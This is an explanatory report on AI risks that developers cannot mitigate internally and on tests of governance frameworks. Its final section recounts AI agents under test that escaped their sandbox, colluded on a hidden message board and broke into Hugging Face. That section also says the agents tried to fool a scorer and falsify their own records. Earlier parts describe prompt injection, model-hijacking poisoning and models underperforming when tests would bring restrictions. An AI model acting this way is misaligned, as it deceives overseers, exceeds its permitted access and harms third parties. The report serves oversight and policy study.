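# Risks AI developers cannot mitigate internally, and how governance frameworks address them

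## What developers' safety measures can and cannot reach

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop them and do most of the day-to-day work of keeping them safe. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, test them for dangerous abilities, monitor how customers use them and guard them against theft. These internal measures work within the developer's own organisation and services, but some severe risks arise outside, for instance on a customer's computers or in the offices of a foreign intelligence service. Someone else has to address those risks, usually a government, through a law, an agreement with other governments or a power to intervene. The limits of the developer's role depend a good deal on how a model is made and who holds it at each stage.

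### Models, weights, agents and deployers

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. During training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets one wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights fit on ordinary storage. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model, or train it further for their own purposes, without the developer knowing.

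Developers differ in how widely they share their models' weights. A closed model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud provider, and customers send it requests over the internet. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further for a particular task. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download.

By itself, a model only turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Engineers make an AI agent by connecting the model to software tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a program that runs code, so that it can plan a step, take it, look at the result and plan the next. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already sent a payment by the time anyone looks. The deployer is the organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or work, such as a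 defence ministry or a bank with an automated help desk.

### From training to release

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. While gathering text, images and code, the developer can remove material that would teach dangerous skills, such as virology papers that could help someone make a pathogen. Filtering at this scale is expensive and prone to error, and it seems to work better on a whole field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour. But its effects last, and according to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the data can be ten times more effective at preventing later retraining for harmful ends than defences added after training.

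The main training run then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. From this stage on, the model's weights can be stolen, so the developer has to control which people and software can access the files and the systems that hold them.

After that run, the model has broad knowledge but little restraint. In further training, people rate its outputs and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Developers also write attacks that a malicious user might try, then train the model to resist them. But human approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but not at answering correctly. Developers can also train only against attacks they have seen. A public effort to break leading models collected more than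 60,000 successful attacks.

Next, evaluators test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and "red teams" play the part of attackers. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated policies under which they add stricter safeguards or hold a model back if such tests show that it has certain dangerous abilities.

A developer's own staff use a model before any customer sees it, often to write code and do research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of one leading developer, treats this internal use as a distinct danger because the model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Developers can take ordinary precautions: limiting what the model can access, reviewing the code it writes, isolating risky tasks and keeping thorough records. Anthropic plans to log all its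 critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious conduct by people and models. Outsiders see little of this. In *Control Failure*, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues that rules which apply only on "deployment" or "release" will do little about harm from models still in internal use.

A developer can release a model to a small group of users first and then widen access. The developer can also check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and correct or withdraw the model. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's service. If the developer publishes the weights instead, users can run the model on their own machines, where the only remaining safeguards are those in the weights, and a skilled user can train those away.

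### Three categories of risk

Autonomous action against human interests means an AI system doing harm that no person told it to do. The system need not be malicious or conscious. The harm may arise because training rewarded a poor substitute for what the developer wanted, or because the model drew the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent with access to a company's servers could do real damage by making the same kind of error.

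Writers often discuss such events under the heading "loss of control", but they define the term differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies the term more broadly still. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places on its loss-of-control scale several incidents that people could still stop, among them the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It seems best to distinguish AI acting against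 human interests from loss of control, meaning a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. An agent that wipes a database has acted against human interests, but its owners have not lost control of it as long as they can switch it off.

In model hijacking, an unauthorized person takes control of a model. The hijacker may steal the weights, train away the safeguards and run a private copy. Or the hijacker may take over a running copy without stealing the weights, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read and obey (prompt injection).

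Specialists in machine-learning security use "model hijacking" in a much narrower sense. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) describes an attacker who slips data into the training set of somebody else's image classifier so that it also performs a second, hidden task. The attacker pairs each label of the hidden task with a label of the original one and disguises the hidden task's images to look like the owner's. After the owner trains the model, the attacker submits more disguised images and translates the answers back. In one test, a classifier of everyday objects learned to read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on its original task. The owner pays for the computing and may be blamed if the hidden task is illegal. Ordinary data poisoning aims to worsen a model's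 performance, while a backdoor ties a chosen trigger to a chosen output; *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) draws the same distinctions. The attack also counts as hijacking in the broad sense, because an outsider ends up directing the model, but stealing a frontier model's weights is not hijacking in the narrow sense.

"Loss of jurisdictional control" has no settled definition. A reasonable meaning is a state in which no authority willing to act has both legal power and practical reach over a model, its computers or its operators. An authority can easily have one without the other. A court may order a shutdown of machines in a country that ignores the order, or a government may have the machines on its own soil but no legal power over them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government that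 claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of it, since control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) uses its title phrase for a related problem, a failure of control over computing infrastructure that the rightful authorities cannot repair by any independent route. This can happen when the records, admission checks and shut-off mechanisms come to run through the AI systems they were meant to govern.

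A single event can belong to all three categories. If a foreign intelligence service stole an AI agent's weights and the stolen copy then attacked targets the service had not chosen, the copy would be hijacked, acting on its own, and beyond the reach of the victims' courts.

### Why a developer's reach ends

A company may face an attacker with the resources of a state. It can hire good security staff, but it cannot gather intelligence as a state does, and governments do not normally share classified intelligence about planned attacks with it. When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible" (Anthropic, 2026).

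Other people may already have copies of the model, either because the developer released it or because someone stole it. A hosting site can take down an open-weight model, but the people who have downloaded it keep their copies.

A deployer decides how an agent is used, including which tools, data and permissions it gets and how critical the systems it touches are. These choices largely determine how much harm a mistake can do. Governments can overrule both developers and deployers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how, after a US directive of June 2026, an administrative order can withdraw a commercial frontier model from foreign users without notice.

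Even a developer with perfect control of its own models would not control the overall risk, which also depends on its competitors. Anthropic's policy therefore lists safety measures for the whole industry that Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone.

Lastly, a developer's own tests may miss dangerous abilities, even with full access to the model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) observed in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that tests can sometimes demonstrate such an ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. Models have since become better at telling a test from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions.

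### Impossible, or only costly

Developers could remove some of the risks they leave in place. To identify these, suppose a developer had ample money, time and will, but only the powers of a private company. If it could then remove the risk, the obstacle is cost or neglect, and incentives such as legal liability, a binding standard or pressure from customers can help. If it still could not, a fine would achieve nothing. Someone with other powers has to act, such as an intelligence service that shares what it knows about attackers, or a group of governments that can bind rival firms in several countries.

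In May 2025, Anthropic introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources, which it reports doing alone and at reasonable cost. It says the safeguards its earlier policy foresaw for more capable models might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic has a stake in which measures count as impossible, since it need not take those measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts a related argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because that finding would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Having an independent body judge whether a model has reached the threshold would partly solve this incentive problem.

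Many risks also remain because of ordinary pressures within a company. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents from different product teams at IBM. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering cost, twelve said that safeguards made the agent perform worse, and nine said that time pressure led their teams to postpone them. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that lay in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their job. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that was "not a priority" for the colleagues who had built it. The team could not fix the flaw itself, but IBM could have ordered a repair. The interviewees were building products rather than training frontier models, so the proportions may not apply to frontier developers, but the pressures they describe are hardly unique to IBM.

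Two of the five reasons don't fit the division well. Any one company can pause its work when a model looks dangerous, but it can't secure the intended result alone if others carry on. An incentive that acts on a single firm is therefore of little use, and the same rule has to bind its rivals. Testing is limited partly because nobody has some of the necessary knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. An outside examiner would face the same difficulty, but it could still insist on a wide safety margin wherever a decision depends on a model lacking some dangerous ability. A developer in a hurry to release has reason to keep that margin narrow.

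## How to test whether a governance framework is adequate

A governance framework is a set of rules, duties and powers for managing AI risk. It may be a law, a voluntary accord, an international agreement or a company's own policy. Even a detailed, widely obeyed framework may do little about the danger that prompted it, for instance because it places no duty on the person who could prevent the harm. No agreed test exists for whether a framework is adequate for risks that developers cannot handle alone. The six questions below bring together points that researchers mostly raise separately, under different names and usually about one kind of framework at a time.

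1. Reach: does the framework bind the actor who controls the outcome?
2. Trigger: does the dangerous event itself set off a duty?
3. Independent information: would an authority learn of the event without relying on the developer?
4. Power to act in time: can that authority do anything useful before the harm occurs?
5. A standard of tolerable risk: by what measure does anyone judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safety measures are in place?
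6. Durability: does the framework still work when someone defects from it or the danger crosses a border?

### A stolen model and a 15-day deadline

Suppose a country requires every developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. A thief copies the weights of a frontier model, trains away the safeguards and runs the copy on rented computers in another country, whose government declines to help. The developer discovers the theft six weeks later.

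The law binds the developer, which lost control of the outcome when the copy left its servers. The thief and the company renting out the computers now have that control, but the law places no duty on either. Reach matters because the other provisions do little if they apply to the wrong people, and the people who should be bound are often not those who suffer the harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey defined responsibility by whether an actor ought to lead, has the skills and resources to help, and contributes to the harm. By that definition, the developer in the example ought to lead but can no longer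 do much.

The invented law does better on its trigger, because a theft is a definite event that sets off a duty to report. Company policies are often vaguer. Many of those that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* call for stronger safeguards once a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much help is meaningful. But theft is the law's only trigger, so nobody acquires a new duty when the thief strips out the safeguards or launches a first attack.

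The authority also depends on the developer for its information. Even an honest developer that takes six weeks to notice the theft may report it 57 days after it happened, and a less honest one might decide that unusual network traffic doesn't yet count as discovering a theft. An intelligence service, an auditor with access to the security logs, or a cloud company with its own duty to report could inform the authority independently. Developers have volunteered little outside scrutiny of this kind, and none of the 12 companies in the grading promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

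Once the authority has the report, it can warn banks and hospitals, but it cannot switch off a computer abroad. A copied model could be attacking targets within hours, so a fifteen-day deadline is far too long if the aim is to intercept it, though reasonable for an inquiry into how the theft happened. A sensible deadline would depend on how fast the harm can spread and how long the remedy takes.

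Officials must then decide whether the warnings are enough. The law does not specify a level of risk at which they may stop taking action, so a minister could claim to have complied after doing nothing more or after disconnecting half the banking network.

Finally, the thief has escaped the law by crossing a border. Because the computers are abroad, the law falls short on both reach and durability, but the two failures need different remedies. A duty on domestic cloud companies would extend the law's reach but wouldn't cover computers abroad, which would require an agreement with other governments. A voluntary accord can also fail on durability, even when no one crosses a border, if one signatory finds its promise too burdensome and drops it.

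The law partly passes one of the six tests and fails the other five. Counting passes would be a mistake, though, because a clear trigger does not make up for a lack of reach. The law may still be worth having, because a late warning lets potential victims fix their weaknesses, but it is inadequate as the only protection against a stolen model.

### Grading the companies' own policies

Twelve companies have published safety policies in line with promises made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded the policies, as they stood in 2025, on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted parts. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which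 measurements trigger safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, and risk governance covers who decides, who checks and what the public learns.

The graders scored each policy on each criterion as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 meant the policy did not mention the criterion, 50 meant it covered the criterion moderately well but left important gaps, and 100 meant it met the highest possible standard. Policies scored higher for wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider". The graders weighted the criteria by how important they considered each one. Two researchers scored the policies first, and two more reviewed all 780 results for consistency.

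| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
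| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from not adopting provisions that other companies have already written. The rest may be harder to fix. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6 per cent, and the policies mostly describe research that the companies hope to do. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's, for example, is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

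Critics could object that such a checklist rewards paperwork, and Stelling and colleagues concede much of the point. They graded documents, not conduct, so a careless company that promises a great deal may outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. The graders also didn't judge whether a promised process was any good. A company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. Amazon got the top mark for security measures, 74 per cent, with a description that fills nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. A rival scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the two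 almost equally. The graders also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, the company in third place.

When a company publishes its promises, outsiders can check whether it keeps or weakens them. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout parts of its policy, and anyone could see the change because both versions were public. California can now fine a company for violating its own policy, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A grader who lowers a policy's score for saying "may" gives the company a reason to make firmer commitments.

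The objection is stronger against grading documents alone than against asking what would happen in a particular event. A regulator could stage a mock theft and time how long the news took to reach someone with the power to act, and better drafting would not shorten that time. Ordinary audits don't always go this far. The Anthropic policy that was graded promised an outside review roughly once a year of whether staff had followed the procedures, but not of whether the procedures kept the risk down.

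### How much risk is tolerable

Older industries answer the fifth question with numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets this limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly apply the rule that an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

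AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stricter safeguards. Capability is easier to test than risk but is only a proxy for it. The same model becomes more dangerous if attackers grow more skilled or find cheaper ways to use it, even if its test scores stay the same. A threshold should therefore include a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards, but company policies often omit this margin. Some policies specify the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, and according to Stelling and colleagues, no company's policy specifies both a level of harm and its acceptable probability.

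Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others already create. The graded policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all contained some version of this comparison. It has a respectable precedent in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But transport regulators compare against a fairly stable baseline, while AI developers compare against human performance, a competitor's model or their own last one. If each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the risk can rise to about two and a half times its original level after ten releases without anyone breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. A framework that limits only marginal risk therefore fails the fifth question. It is also weak on the sixth, because one company's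 lower standards become everyone's baseline.

### What 272 experts expect

Regulators would need some estimate of how large the risks are to set an absolute limit. Saeri and colleagues tried to provide one with a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks from an existing catalogue and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

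| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
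| Society and environment | Centralised power; inequality and unemployment; devalued human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| System safety and limits | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliable performance; lack of transparency; AI welfare; interactions among many agents |

For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

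Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, and the probability of catastrophe from competitive races fell from about 17 to 7 per cent. All 24 risks still stayed above 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities (12), weapons and cyberattacks (12), environmental harm (12), inequality and unemployment (11), and centralised power (11). Adding these figures would not give the overall probability of catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks.

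There are good reasons to distrust these numbers as a basis for regulation. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks above 10 per cent. The description of pragmatic mitigations was so brief that each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, so the results do not measure the effect of any actual law. Even a precise average can mislead because, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, a single score can hide the uncertainty behind it.

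But the estimates could be badly wrong and still matter. A 5 per cent chance over five years is about 1 per cent a year, a hundred times the level the UK calls unacceptable for a nuclear plant. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's judgements broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. Even a tenth of the lowest estimates would be ten times the nuclear limit. The comparison with the nuclear limit is rough, because that limit concerns deaths at a single plant, while the panel was judging a whole technology and could count a $100 billion loss in which nobody died.

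A company that refuses to use expert estimates still has to judge the risk. Even if it names no acceptable level, it chooses one when it decides which safeguards are enough, and outsiders cannot examine that choice. Established risk-management standards allow for expert opinion where accidents are too rare to supply data. It seems reasonable to use the panel's figures to decide which risks need evidence of safety before a company proceeds. But the figures are too imprecise for a rule that permits a risk at 9 per cent and forbids it at 11, since a small change in the definition of catastrophe could move a risk across the line.

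### How well a country would cope

The harm a given model does also depends on where people use it. One country's hospitals may recover in an afternoon from a cyberattack that closes another's for a week, so the second country needs earlier warning under the same law. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators for measuring such differences.

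Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as its reliance on digital services, the health of its population and the presence of extremist groups. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover straight after a shock. Its indicators include how quickly organisations install security updates, how many cybersecurity professionals the country has and how much medicine it keeps in reserve. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more security staff, protecting critical infrastructure and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The prototype applies these indicators to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks.

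Gandhi and colleagues applied the indicators to Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own cybersecurity. They did not attempt an overall score. Some of the data were out of date, and without a defined ideal or comparable results from other countries, the researchers could not tell whether Australia's performance was good enough. There is also no firm evidence about which indicators matter most, so they are more useful for finding weak points than for certifying that a country is ready.

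The prototype has no indicators for loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but concluded that nobody had yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

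## AI agents acting on their own: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended. It could have prevented this particular attack with its own measures, but Hugging Face had to detect the intruders and shut them out.

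### From May to August

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. Developers use such tests to learn what a model could do for a hacker, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

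According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent without internet access tried to break into an internal OpenAI service to get linked files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the same service asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

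By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and had a new message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining intruders the next day. By then, agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

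Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from end to end, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data were safe. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. It published its technical report five weeks later, on the same day as METR's.

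### What the agents were trying to do

The two August reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In its account, the agents were trying to get the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

METR found that the agents knew how to produce the flag for any task before they attacked Hugging Face. They had worked it out within hours of setting up the message board. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

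The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a developer believes its agents were looking for answers, it will hide the answers better. If the agents were trying to deceive whoever marked the test, results from other automatically marked tests, including safety tests, become harder to trust. METR's account is based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and it explains why so many agents also tried to falsify their own records. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials. Their reasoning was about the scorer, not human reviewers, and OpenAI largely agrees on this point.

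Both organisations blame much of the attack on impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, then joined because it might help the others. Some ran experiments to gather information for the group, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own task. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

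### What OpenAI could have fixed

An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that the company monitored the agents its staff used for coding, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI has since installed a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, and estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff must now pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

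The agents' environment was also poorly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that did. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of nuclear safety systems, told Booth that this meant the environment was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their safety systems from the internet. OpenAI has since put risky tests inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls.

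OpenAI's least excusable failure was continuing the tests. Its staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and in July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. The company restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes in its report that the people in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI could have corrected all of this on its own, so it failed to do so because of neglect or cost.

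It is less clear that such measures would hold against the next model. Agents found another way out about two days after OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July. The employee who spoke to Booth considered it "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI's estimate comes from people who already knew what to look for, and even after the alert that did work, on 19 July, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

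Some safeguards also defeat the purpose of the test. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products made the models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But someone who stole the weights would run the model without these safeguards, and a developer that never tests it without them cannot know what the stolen model could do.

### What OpenAI could not do for others

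Hugging Face's servers had flaws in how they processed uploaded datasets, and only Hugging Face could fix them. OpenAI also could not stop strangers from leaving their passwords on the internet. The agents also used accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted alarm system. A smaller company might not have noticed it. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions, after the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

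OpenAI might never have noticed the attack on Hugging Face either. Its alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on its own systems, so there would have been no alert if the agents had stopped on 13 July. Hugging Face had traces of OpenAI's systems in its logs but had not identified the attacker, so the police knew of a break-in but had no suspect. Each company held part of the evidence until they compared it on 20 July.

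OpenAI also could not judge its own conduct convincingly. No law required it to disclose what had happened, according to Booth. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the admission, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI was fairly candid about the missed warnings in its eventual report, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report leaves out the exact prompt the agents received.

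### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

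The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The questions excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

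OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. The investigators could not run the prototype because OpenAI had locked it away. They also disclosed that they were aware while drafting that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

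Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

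Even so, the investigators contradicted OpenAI on the motive. When they pointed out that their first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much larger one. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the records covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity. Their account of what the agents did that week is therefore fairly reliable.

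The public can judge whether OpenAI handled the warnings properly and whether its repairs will work only from the company's own account and some checking by CrowdStrike, a security firm that advised it. A regulator relying on this arrangement would not have independent information in the sense of the third adequacy question, because OpenAI decided whether to invite investigators, which dates they could examine and what they could publish. Anthropic has since given METR broader, though also voluntary, terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents: eight weeks with an option to extend, access to transcripts from outside the incident dates, and employees who are free to share confidential information.

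### The same summer at other organisations

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. On closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no sign that they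 had goals beyond the assigned task.

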